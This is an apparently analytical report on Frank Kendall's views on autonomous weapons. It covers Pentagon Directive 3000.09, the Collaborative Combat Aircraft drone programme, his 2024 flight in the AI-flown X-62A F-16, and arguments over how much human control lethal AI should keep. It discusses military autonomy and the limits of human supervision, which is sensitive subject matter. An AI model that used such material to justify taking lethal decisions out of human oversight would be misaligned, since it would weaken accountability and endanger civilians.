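# Frank Kendall on military AI autonomy after flying in an AI-piloted F-16

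## Frank Kendall, his drone fighter programme and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Frank Kendall is an American engineer, lawyer and former defence official. From 2021 to 2025 he was Secretary of the Air Force, the civilian who heads the US Air Force and Space Force. On 2 May 2024 he rode in an F-16 fighter flown by an AI agent, software that has learned to choose an aircraft's manoeuvres. Kendall argues that AI-piloted aircraft will take over much of air combat, and in 2026 he published a book on the subject, *Lethal Autonomy*. As secretary he also started a programme to build Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly and fight while directed from a crewed fighter.

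Kendall spent much of his career developing and buying weapons, including as the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama. He is also a lawyer who has done unpaid human rights work, which Breaking Defense, in *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), linked to his awareness of the ethical problems in the CCA programme. Both backgrounds show in his public statements, in which he predicts that autonomous weapons will win in combat and keeps asking which person will be held responsible when one of them kills unlawfully.

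### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by how a human is involved in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. For example, a battery of interceptor missiles guarding an air base might detect an object by radar, calculate its path and label it a hostile missile. If the battery waits for an officer to approve the shot, the human is in the loop. If it fires by itself while an officer watches a screen and can stop it, the human is on the loop, which Kendall calls supervision. If nobody is watching or nobody can stop it, the human is out of the loop.

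A hypothetical example with round numbers shows why an army might want the automatic setting. If an incoming missile travels at 1.5 kilometres a second and the radar detects it 60 kilometres away, the crew has 40 seconds to respond, including the interceptor's flight time. If twenty missiles arrive together, the crew has two seconds for each, and an officer who must approve every shot will probably lose the base.

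Armed forces accepted this reasoning well before the current wave of AI. Breaking Defense pointed out that Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, and Aegis, the Navy's shipborne one, have long had fully automatic modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Human supervision in these modes can be minimal. An officer with a stop switch and two seconds per missile is formally on the loop, but in practice can do little more than turn the battery off.

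Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, objects to the whole scheme. Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop somewhere, because people designed the battery, decided where to put it, limited what it may fire at and chose when to switch it to automatic. In Deveraux's view, the dispute over the last seconds before a shot draws attention away from the decisions that matter more. Deveraux cites Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and the service's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

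This view has some merit. A commander who activates a weapon in the wrong place has made the fatal mistake well before it launches a missile. But if someone is always "in the loop", the phrase no longer distinguishes a battery that needs approval to fire from one that does not, and most of the debate is about that difference. The old terms are still useful for describing what a weapon does after a person activates it, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone used it responsibly.

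### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a human in the loop. Officials usually call it Directive 3000.09, and its first version dates from November 2012. Its central rule, which the 2023 version keeps, is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

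The directive then divides weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator is able to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

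Under these definitions, Deveraux notes, a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "out of the loop" for autonomous ones and "on the loop" for human-supervised autonomous ones. Lethal autonomy, the subject of this report, is the ability that distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous under the directive depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive's glossary, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a whole class of targets, such as every aircraft of a given model, is too broad. The software may put the selected targets in order and time the shot. A pilot who assigns a drone to four fighters on the radar screen, and lets it decide which to attack first and when to fire, is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but the drone would be an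 autonomous weapon if the pilot sent it to shoot down any fighter of that type it met.

The directive forbids neither. An autonomous weapon has to pass a senior review, in which three top officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before the services field it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. They and a third official check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it can't, it will break off or ask the operator for more input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

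Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons, such as a missile battery in automatic mode, that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones are also exempt, which could matter for an uncrewed jet that shoots at an incoming missile.

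This structure explains why the policy has never required a human in the loop, although many people assume it does. Requiring a human to approve every shot would have banned the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. "Appropriate" judgment is a looser standard that a commander can meet beforehand by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

It is unclear how loose this standard is. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. Deveraux, who wants the armed forces to be able to use such weapons, makes a similar complaint, that the policy covers development in detail but gives commanders little guidance on use. Both are right about the text. The glossary defines "operating state" and "state transition matrix" but not the appropriate level of judgment, on which the policy depends.

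The 2023 revision placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, with the addition of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for working out which weapons need senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who spoke for the update, played down any major change of policy in an interview with Breaking Defense. The Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment. Human Rights Watch noted that the new text uses "will" where the old one used "shall", which signals an obligation, so the change could matter legally. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the department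 had not meant anything by the new wording.

The law of armed conflict, the treaty and customary law that limits violence in war, applies alongside the directive. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and aim only at military targets. They must not attack even a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to follow this law, and it requires a legal review of each system.

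Some of these duties suit a machine better than others. Telling a fighter from an airliner is largely a matter of recognition, and engineers can measure how often software gets it wrong. Weighing civilian deaths against the value of a target in a particular battle is harder to test. Air combat is probably one of the easier settings because few civilians fly in contested airspace, but that advantage is lost if the aircraft also strikes targets on the ground. The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and its glossary specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

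On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update, asking what would offset them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. In late July the update was still pending, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, was urging the Pentagon to use it to tighten the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 version is the safest guide to the policy. That version was also in force when Kendall made his best-known remarks as Air Force secretary.

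In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons. Officials acknowledged that these projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The directive relies on the Pentagon's ethical principles for much of what it adds on AI, so this is a weakness in the part that the 2023 revision was supposed to strengthen.

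### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

In March 2023, Kendall told an Air & Space Forces Association symposium that his planners were assuming a fleet of 1,000 drones. He allowed two for each of 200 next-generation fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s, the Air Force's current stealth fighter. The figure was an assumption for planning bases, training and maintenance, not an order. In June 2026, the U.S. Air Force still intended to field approximately 1,000, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

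The Air Force wants drones it can afford to buy in large numbers, chiefly for a possible war with China. Its goal is to pay no more than a third of the price of an F-35 for each one, or less than about $30 million, according to *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that ceiling, 1,000 drones would cost $30 billion, roughly the price of 330 F-35s. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter purchases, told reporters in June 2026 that the Air Force was meeting the goal or doing better. The actual price is secret, so outsiders cannot check his claim. The purchase price also leaves out what it costs to base, maintain and replace the aircraft.

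In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics, an established maker of military drones, and Anduril, a much younger defence company, to continue designing and building prototypes. It did not select the other three contenders, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. General Atomics' aircraft is the YFQ-42A and Anduril's is the YFQ-44A, with the Y marking a prototype.

The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software under separate contracts. The software decides how the aircraft carries out its task. The split is workable because every supplier has to follow a common technical standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which the government owns. Early in 2026 the Air Force tested the standard by putting software from RTX Collins on the General Atomics aircraft and software from Shield AI on Anduril's, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get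 Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. If the standard works, the Air Force can replace software that performs poorly and keep the same aircraft.

The drones are meant to fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with what Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as "minimal direction" from the pilot of a crewed aircraft alongside, who assigns their tasks. The Air Force calls the drones semi-autonomous. If it is using the directive's definition, a person also selects every target, or every specific group of targets, that a drone attacks. The drone can fly, keep formation, track the target and time the shot on its own.

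That division of labour sits largely in the software, and the Air Force has deliberately bought software that it can update easily. Moving target selection from the pilot to the drone might take little more than a software update. On paper, the directive requires senior review when a modification makes a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous, unless one of the exemptions for defence applies. That review, and officials' honesty in applying it, is therefore a more important barrier than anything in the aircraft's design.

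### From prototypes to production

The YFQ-42A was flying by August 2025. The YFQ-44A followed in late October, months later than planned, because Anduril wanted it to fly semi-autonomously from the start. On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force gave both firms contracts for final development and production. The contracts cover the first three batches, and the service expects to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It had reopened the bidding to all five original competitors before choosing the same two. Nine companies are competing for work on a second version.

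The software contest is still running. Six firms hold contracts that let the Air Force buy software licences at any time over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, also won funding for a first six-month round of development. The Air Force will then narrow the field to one or two firms for another six months of development, and plans to name the main supplier by summer 2027.

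Weapons tests began in the meantime. Anduril's aircraft fired a missile in July 2026, and in November the General Atomics aircraft launched an AIM-120, a standard American air-to-air missile, from its internal bay. Both targets were digital, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, but the Air Force has promised only limited details about it.

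The most serious doubt at this stage is about the drones' autonomy. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California, and Defense One attributed the loss to an error in the autopilot program. Keeping an aircraft in the air is far simpler than fighting with it. Two months later the Air Force ordered the jets into production, about a year before it is due to choose their combat software.

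Helfrich said the crash played no part in the choice of firms. General Atomics had resumed flights with a software fix in May, after a pause of about six weeks. The Air Force also points to how it pays for the mission software. A supplier receives the full licence fee only if users find that its product meets their needs, and the Air Force can turn to another firm if it does not.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the Air Force will be stuck with bad software, but it doesn't show that any of the competing programs is good enough. The missile shots show that the aircraft can release a weapon safely, which is a necessary step, but a digital target falls far short of the directive's standard of realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Emerald Flag and the software rounds may provide better evidence, if the Air Force publishes enough of it.

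The week after his flight, Kendall told a conference, "We'll have uncrewed aircraft that are carrying weapons in the force by about 2030," according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. The Air Force has flown missile-carrying Predator and Reaper drones by remote control since the early 2000s, so he evidently meant aircraft that fly themselves. Two and a half years later, both prototypes have fired missiles and production is under way, so the date looks realistic.

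Funding could still slow the programme. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for it, plus $150 million for advance purchases. At $30 million per aircraft, the larger sum would buy about 33, even if all of it went on airframes, and buying 150 would take between four and five years at that level of funding. A lower price or a bigger budget would shorten that. But Kendall only predicted that armed aircraft would be in the force by about 2030, and a few dozen would be enough to prove him right. He was also running the Air Force at the time, and its plan already had the drones arriving by the end of the decade, so his forecast largely restated his own schedule.

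## The flight in the AI-controlled F-16 on 2 May 2024

Kendall flew in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. For decades the school used it to imitate other aircraft by changing how the jet responded to its controls. An upgrade in 2022 gave it far more computing power and allowed AI agents to fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to build pilots' trust in AI through dogfights, close-range duels in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other.

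### How the AI agents learned to dogfight

The agents learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which software tries a manoeuvre, receives a score for the result and gradually favours manoeuvres that score well. It might gain points for getting behind its opponent and lose them for hitting the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the developers let the agents run "billions" of simulations instead of training them on hundreds of reports of pilots' fights.

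DARPA began with dogfights because human pilots start with them too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that new fighter pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they move on to escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences. In the paper, one team of developers describes its agent, which was a set of smaller programs, each trained for a different part of a fight, and another program that chose between them as the fight went on.

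DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents, ended in 2020 with the best agent beating an expert human pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained the agent to obey the rules that keep pilots safe. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, also said that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". Agents could therefore try turns that would overload a real aircraft. The engineers added structural limits before the agents fought crewed jets.

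Even a careful simulator only approximates the real aircraft. If the simulated F-16 loses less speed in a hard turn than the real one does, an agent will learn to turn too hard, and the mistake may show up only in flight. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, an Associated Press report, Copp (2024) quoted Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, as saying that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The ACE team therefore worked in a loop: the software learned in the simulator and flew the aircraft, and the team then put the flight data back into the simulator for more training (Copp, 2024).

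### The ACE test flights

The ACE team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the first of these, the opponents were simulated, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. During the series, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, in which an error can cause a crash. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the school, said his team could load a new version while the jet waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in flight.

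Machine learning had previously been off limits for software that flies aircraft because of the risk, according to Kohler's (2024) Air Force article, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The X-62A therefore carried safety pilots who could disconnect the AI independently.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team started with the AI defending, then let it attack, and finally flew the two jets almost nose to nose. An officer at the school said in a video, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second. The safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the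 software changed so often that the record covers many versions rather than one proven agent.

Officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Hefron said the question of who won missed much of the tests' purpose, which was to show that a team could test such agents safely. Valpiani defined trust as an agent achieving its objective in the fight while keeping to the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. He acknowledged that the agents sometimes behaved in ways his team did not expect.

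Copp reported that by May 2024, after about two dozen more flights, some versions of the AI were beating human pilots. That is plausible, but without the scores nobody outside the programme can tell how often they won, against whom, or from what starting positions.

### Kendall's hour in the air

On the morning of 2 May 2024 Kendall attended briefings at the school and took questions from its students. He then climbed into the front seat of the X-62A, with a safety pilot behind him. The agent came from Shield AI (2024), one of the firms now competing to supply software for the CCA drones. The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch on condition that they reported nothing until the flight ended.

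The flight lasted an hour. Kendall later said that it included ten or a dozen set-ups, and that he started the automation with a button on his stick. The agent then flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It took Kendall past 550 miles per hour and through turns of 5 g, which made his body feel five times its usual weight. The two jets passed within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance the Air Force had given for the first dogfights. Task & Purpose noted that the fight was simulated, so the aim was to reach a position from which a fighter in real combat could have launched a missile.

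At one point the two aircraft chased each other around a circle. A jet holding 550 miles per hour and 5 g in a level turn takes about 32 seconds to complete a circle some 2.5 kilometres across. Pulling harder tightens the circle, but the extra drag slows the jet and can leave it worse off a few turns later. A pilot can regain some speed by descending. The contest therefore depends on repeatedly managing speed and height slightly better than the opponent, which suits a computer well.

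It also means that both aircraft sink as they turn. Neither was supposed to go below a floor of 10,000 feet. Military Times quoted Kendall as saying that at the floor "the AI would pop the airplane back up and go back into ...". This impressed him, and it is a good example of what Valpiani meant by trust, because the agent kept to a safety rule during a hard fight. The rule is also easy for software to follow, because the aircraft constantly measures its altitude and the limit is fixed. Kendall's account doesn't make clear whether the agent had learned to respect the floor or engineers had programmed it in.

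The Air Force published two versions of its account of the flight, both titled *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. In the first, Hatch and Kozaitis (2024) wrote that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". In the other, they wrote that the controls were untouched "throughout several test runs". The narrower wording is safer because Kendall had a button to press. They don't suggest in either version that a person helped the AI during a fight.

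### What Kendall concluded

Kendall climbed out grinning and told Copp that he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. Copp paraphrased both remarks, so Kendall's exact words are not available.

The two remarks are compatible if "oversight" means a human on the loop, but they conflict if it means a human in the loop. Kendall did not say which he meant.

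Kendall described the flight six days later at a conference on AI and national security. In remarks that DefenseScoop published, he said it was "roughly an even fight" against a "very good" pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced pilot. According to Defense One, he expected machines to do the job better in general because they do not get tired or scared and can handle large amounts of data.

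He told the story again on 16 July 2026, after his book came out, at the Mitchell Institute's online event *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026). This time he concluded that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least", and that it would beat a pilot who was inexperienced or tired.

Both accounts describe a draw or something close to it. In the 2024 account, the opponent was one very good pilot, but by 2026 he represented the best pilots in the Air Force. Kendall sensibly qualified the claim with "at this at least", which seems to restrict it to this kind of flying.

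A dozen set-ups against one pilot cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. Even if each had produced a clear winner, which nobody has reported, an agent good enough to beat this pilot in 70% of fights would win six or fewer of the twelve about 12% of the time. An agent that lost 70% of fights would win six or more just as often. "Roughly even" is therefore consistent with an AI that was clearly better or clearly worse than its opponent. Kendall may have known the classified results of other flights, in which case his later claim could rest on more than he saw that day, but he presented it as the lesson of his own flight.

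### From flying to firing

The weak point in Kendall's reasoning is the step from manoeuvring to launching weapons. A pilot who fires a missile has decided at least that the other aircraft is a lawful target and that this is the moment to shoot. The flight tested only skills relevant to the second decision, since everyone involved had agreed beforehand that the only other aircraft in the fight was the enemy.

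The AI may not have had to find the other aircraft itself. During the earlier dogfights, the X-62A and the crewed F-16 sent each other their positions, mainly for safety, according to The War Zone's *New Radar Sought To Help X-62A Test Jet Take Next Leap*. The X-62A had no sensors that could follow an opponent all the way round the aircraft, and a radar in the nose covers only a cone in front. Human pilots rely heavily on their eyes in a dogfight, and much of their work is keeping the other aircraft in sight. The Air Force was still looking for a better radar for the jet months after Kendall's flight, so his flight probably used the same data link.

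In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot lists similar gaps in the X-62A work, which did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air-to-air combat. Kendall's flight also had no airliner to avoid and no friendly fighter to confuse with the enemy. A test of the decision to fire would need all of these and would have to count the times the agent shot at the wrong aircraft as well as the times it won.

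By the definitions in Directive 3000.09, the agent worked like a semi-autonomous weapon, because people had selected its target before take-off. The flight is reasonable evidence that AI can reach a firing position in a dogfight, but it provides almost no evidence about lethal autonomy and none about whether software can judge when an attack would harm too many civilians.

Before Kendall flew, Gray, the chief test pilot, said that seeing the X-62A as an aircraft that can dogfight "misses the point", because every lesson from it applies to any task one could give an autonomous system. He is probably right about the methods. A team that has learned to load, supervise and switch off a learning agent in a dogfight can do the same when it tests target recognition. But the agent's own skill does not carry over, because practising tight turns does not teach it to tell a bomber from an airliner.

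Andrew Hunter, Kendall's acquisition chief, was more cautious later in 2024. He told reporters that the Air Force knew how to do some things well with autonomy and knew it could not yet do others. He said it would use autonomy only for the first group and leave the rest to people, and that the mix would change over time.

### Later tests and the VENOM aircraft

Some of the gaps have narrowed since. On 23 February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent aboard the X-62A had flown manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. A more relevant test, called HAVE HEAT, followed two months later. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how the X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft, and how the agent used the pod's live data to steer towards a T-38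 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, counted 27 completed intercepts in eight flights.

*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) notes that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. In HAVE HEAT, the agent worked from what its own aircraft could sense, which answers part of the objection about the data link, but it did not have to decide whether the T-38 was hostile. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its operators, which is closer to the problem of control over weapons. The Air Force has released few details of how those rules performed.

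The Air Force has also been fitting six ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets AI fly them, in a project called VENOM. The first of these jets flew in June 2026 and an AI agent took control in the air in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The equipment doesn't require changes to the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can take over by flipping a switch. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) quotes an officer in the project who said in 2024 that a VENOM aircraft will never fly without a person aboard.

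VENOM shows that AI control no longer depends on a single experimental jet, and it gives DARPA several aircraft on which to test agents in teams. The results published so far cover flight control, not combat. DARPA (2026) announced the July flights on 16 July, the same day Kendall told his audience how good the AI had been in 2024. Valpiani, who had given Kendall his final instructions before the 2024 flight and was now running the DARPA programme, was more guarded. He said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

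Valpiani was talking about combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire at aircraft they cannot see. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that this has gradually become the main form of air combat. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described it in September 2026 as the next step, now that AI routinely flies mock dogfights. At such distances, the software would have to identify each aircraft from sensor data before anyone fires. The Air Force still expects people to be at least on the loop for that decision, especially to authorise lethal attacks, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*.

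## Human judgment and responsibility when machines decide to fire

Kendall argues that people are too slow to approve every shot, and that software may eventually choose targets better than they do. He also says that humans will stay in control, and that someone must be accountable when a machine kills unlawfully. Whether these positions are consistent depends largely on what he means by control.

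### The argument from speed

On 2 December 2023, Kendall told the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of American defence officials, politicians and executives, that time was "the critical parameter on the battlefield" and that AI would do complicated things much faster and more accurately than people. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he concluded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. People could watch over the AI, he said, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose."

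How far this is true depends on distance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two identical drones detect each other at the same moment, and both carry missiles that average one kilometre a second. Drone A's software identifies its target and fires after half a second. Drone B's software is just as fast, but it needs approval from a pilot, who takes five seconds to look and approve. Sending signals to the pilot and back takes another half second, so drone B is ready to fire after six seconds.

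| Distance between the drones | A's missile arrives | B is ready to fire | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 4.5 s | 6 s | B is lost before it can fire |
| 10 km | 10.5 s | 6 s | Both fire, but B's missile arrives 5.5 s after A's |
| 60 km | 60.5 s | 6 s | The same 5.5 s, now under a tenth of the missile's flight time |

If A's missile hits, drone B loses every fight that starts within 5.5 kilometres. At 60 kilometres, a better radar or a longer-ranged missile probably matters more than the pilot's five seconds. Kendall's claim is therefore weakest for combat beyond visual range.

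The argument is stronger when many targets arrive at once, as in the earlier example of the missile battery, and strongest when the enemy jams the radio link and no approval can get through. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit autonomous weapons, conceded in April 2026 that jamming is the best case for taking people out of the loop. But the group also quoted Paul Scharre, a leading writer on autonomous weapons, who points out that a person only has to authorise the weapon's targets, not steer it, and that in many uses this takes little time. "You will lose" is too sweeping, although it is a fair description of a close fight or a mass attack.

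### What a supervisor can do

Kendall's warning that a supervisor who intervenes will lose applies only when the machine is right, so supervisors still have a purpose. A supervisor who stops a drone from shooting at an enemy fighter may lose the drone. Stopping it from shooting at an airliner doesn't carry that risk, because there is no fight to lose. It is hard for the supervisor to tell these situations apart in time.

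Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that people need at least roughly three seconds to form even a basic picture of what is going on, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so they are only a rough guide to what a pilot needs. The group also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it, which gets worse under time pressure.

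Its main example is the Patriot missile battery. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot shot down a friendly Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to react. The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Later a tactical director took that step by ordering launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. The director either did not know that the order would let the system fire or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

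The group wants a law that guarantees a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon fires, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Drone B's pilot already takes five seconds, so in the timeline the law would affect the outcome only at short range. The group accepts that time is not enough without training and displays that explain the machine's recommendation. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised the same worry about targeting more broadly, warning that AI may move faster than people can authenticate its targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

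A human supervisor is more useful when there are minutes to act than when there are only seconds. A supervisor who fails to stop a drone's first bad shot can still recall the drone before it fires again, and can ground other drones running the same software. This limits the damage from a fault but doesn't help the people hit by the first missile.

### The argument from performance

Kendall's argument from performance would apply even if there were plenty of time to decide. At the Mitchell Institute event in July 2026, he said that once AI does a better job than a person of "deciding who to kill", we should "let the AI do it". He added, "But you got to be confident of that." Military Times reported that he stressed that the machine doesn't feel fear or fatigue, and that armed people risk acting on emotion. His standard is fairly high, since he wants the machine to be better than a person at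 their best, not just a tired one.

Kendall's example was an Army rifle range, where targets pop up and a soldier decides whether to shoot. He finds it easy to imagine AI being perfect at this. It probably could be, but a rifle range is an unusually easy test, because someone decided beforehand which targets are hostile and an instructor can mark every shot right or wrong. On a battlefield, a man with a rifle may be an enemy fighter, a soldier trying to surrender or a farmer guarding his animals, and often nobody finds out which he was.

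Human Rights Watch argued in *Making the Case* (2016) that telling such people apart requires reading their intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and doubted that machines would ever do this reliably. Software has since become much better at reading these cues. The shortage of cases with known right answers is a more lasting problem, because without them it is difficult to show that the machine is better.

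Kendall's comparison with a traffic stop is more persuasive. He said many Americans would rather be pulled over by a robot than by a police officer, because a robot can be programmed never to shoot, or to shoot only if a certain thing happens. A frightened officer may shoot a driver who reaches for a wallet, but a robot can wait to see what the driver pulls out, because it risks only its own destruction. An uncrewed jet could likewise hold its fire until it is surer of its target.

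But this advantage conflicts with the argument from speed, because a drone that waits for a better look in a close fight is likely to fire second. In any one engagement, the more the Air Force uses the machine's ability to accept risk, the less it can usually benefit from the machine's quick reactions.

Kendall wants the services to build confidence in the software by verifying that it does exactly what its designers intended, under specific rules. He also wants them to train operators to use it as intended and give them plenty of practice. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, quotes him as saying that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." He would also use intensive simulation to study the operators, including whether their interventions were necessary. This last idea is a good one because it would show how often supervisors catch a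 bad shot and how often they block a good one. Both sides of the debate are mostly guessing about those rates.

A simulation is only useful if it resembles the war that follows. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project. Its early training images came from the Middle East, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until it was trained on new satellite images. Good scores in one theatre are weak evidence of how a system will perform in another, so Kendall's condition of confidence may be much harder to meet than his rifle range example suggests.

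Other critics would object even if the machine scored better. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, published remarks by a speaker who agreed that service members are "sometimes tired, scared, angry", but said they still "bear the moral responsibility for their lethal decisions" and need time for judgment. Kendall also thinks people must be responsible, but he doesn't require the responsible person to make the last decision.

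### Whether Kendall can also promise human control

Kendall told Breaking Defense in July 2024 that "our policy is to have meaningful human control of the application of force" and that the Air Force would keep that policy. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often use the phrase "meaningful human control," which is stricter than the wording of Directive 3000.09.

Kendall went further in a March 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*. The AI company Anthropic had tried to write limits on the use of its technology into a Pentagon contract, including one on fully autonomous killing with no human in the loop. Kendall said that preventing this was good but that laws and policies already prohibited it. If he meant "in the loop" in the usual sense, he was wrong, because the directive contains no such prohibition. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his 2023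 claim that having a human in the loop means losing, because by that reasoning a law requiring one would make the United States lose.

His statements fit together better if people control the weapon as a whole and not each shot. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, takes this approach. He wants the Pentagon to drop terms like "in the loop" and require meaningful human control, exercised by various means at different stages of a weapon's development and use. One example is Kendall's 2022 description of the CCA, in which the pilot of the crewed jet is "essentially calling plays" for the drones. DiNapoli doubts that this puts the pilot in the loop, since a football coach who calls a play is not usually considered to be in it.

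On this reading, people decide what the software may shoot at, how much testing is enough, and where and for how long the drone may search for targets. The machine decides when to fire. This is probably what Kendall means, and it makes him consistent, but it weakens the assurance. Someone who judges in advance must judge a range of situations without knowing which one the drone will meet. Human Rights Watch objects that whether civilian deaths would be excessive depends on conditions at the time of the attack, so deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack.

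That objection matters less as the mission gets smaller. A commander knows most of the relevant facts before sending a drone into airspace without civilian traffic for ten minutes, but not before sending one over a city for a day.

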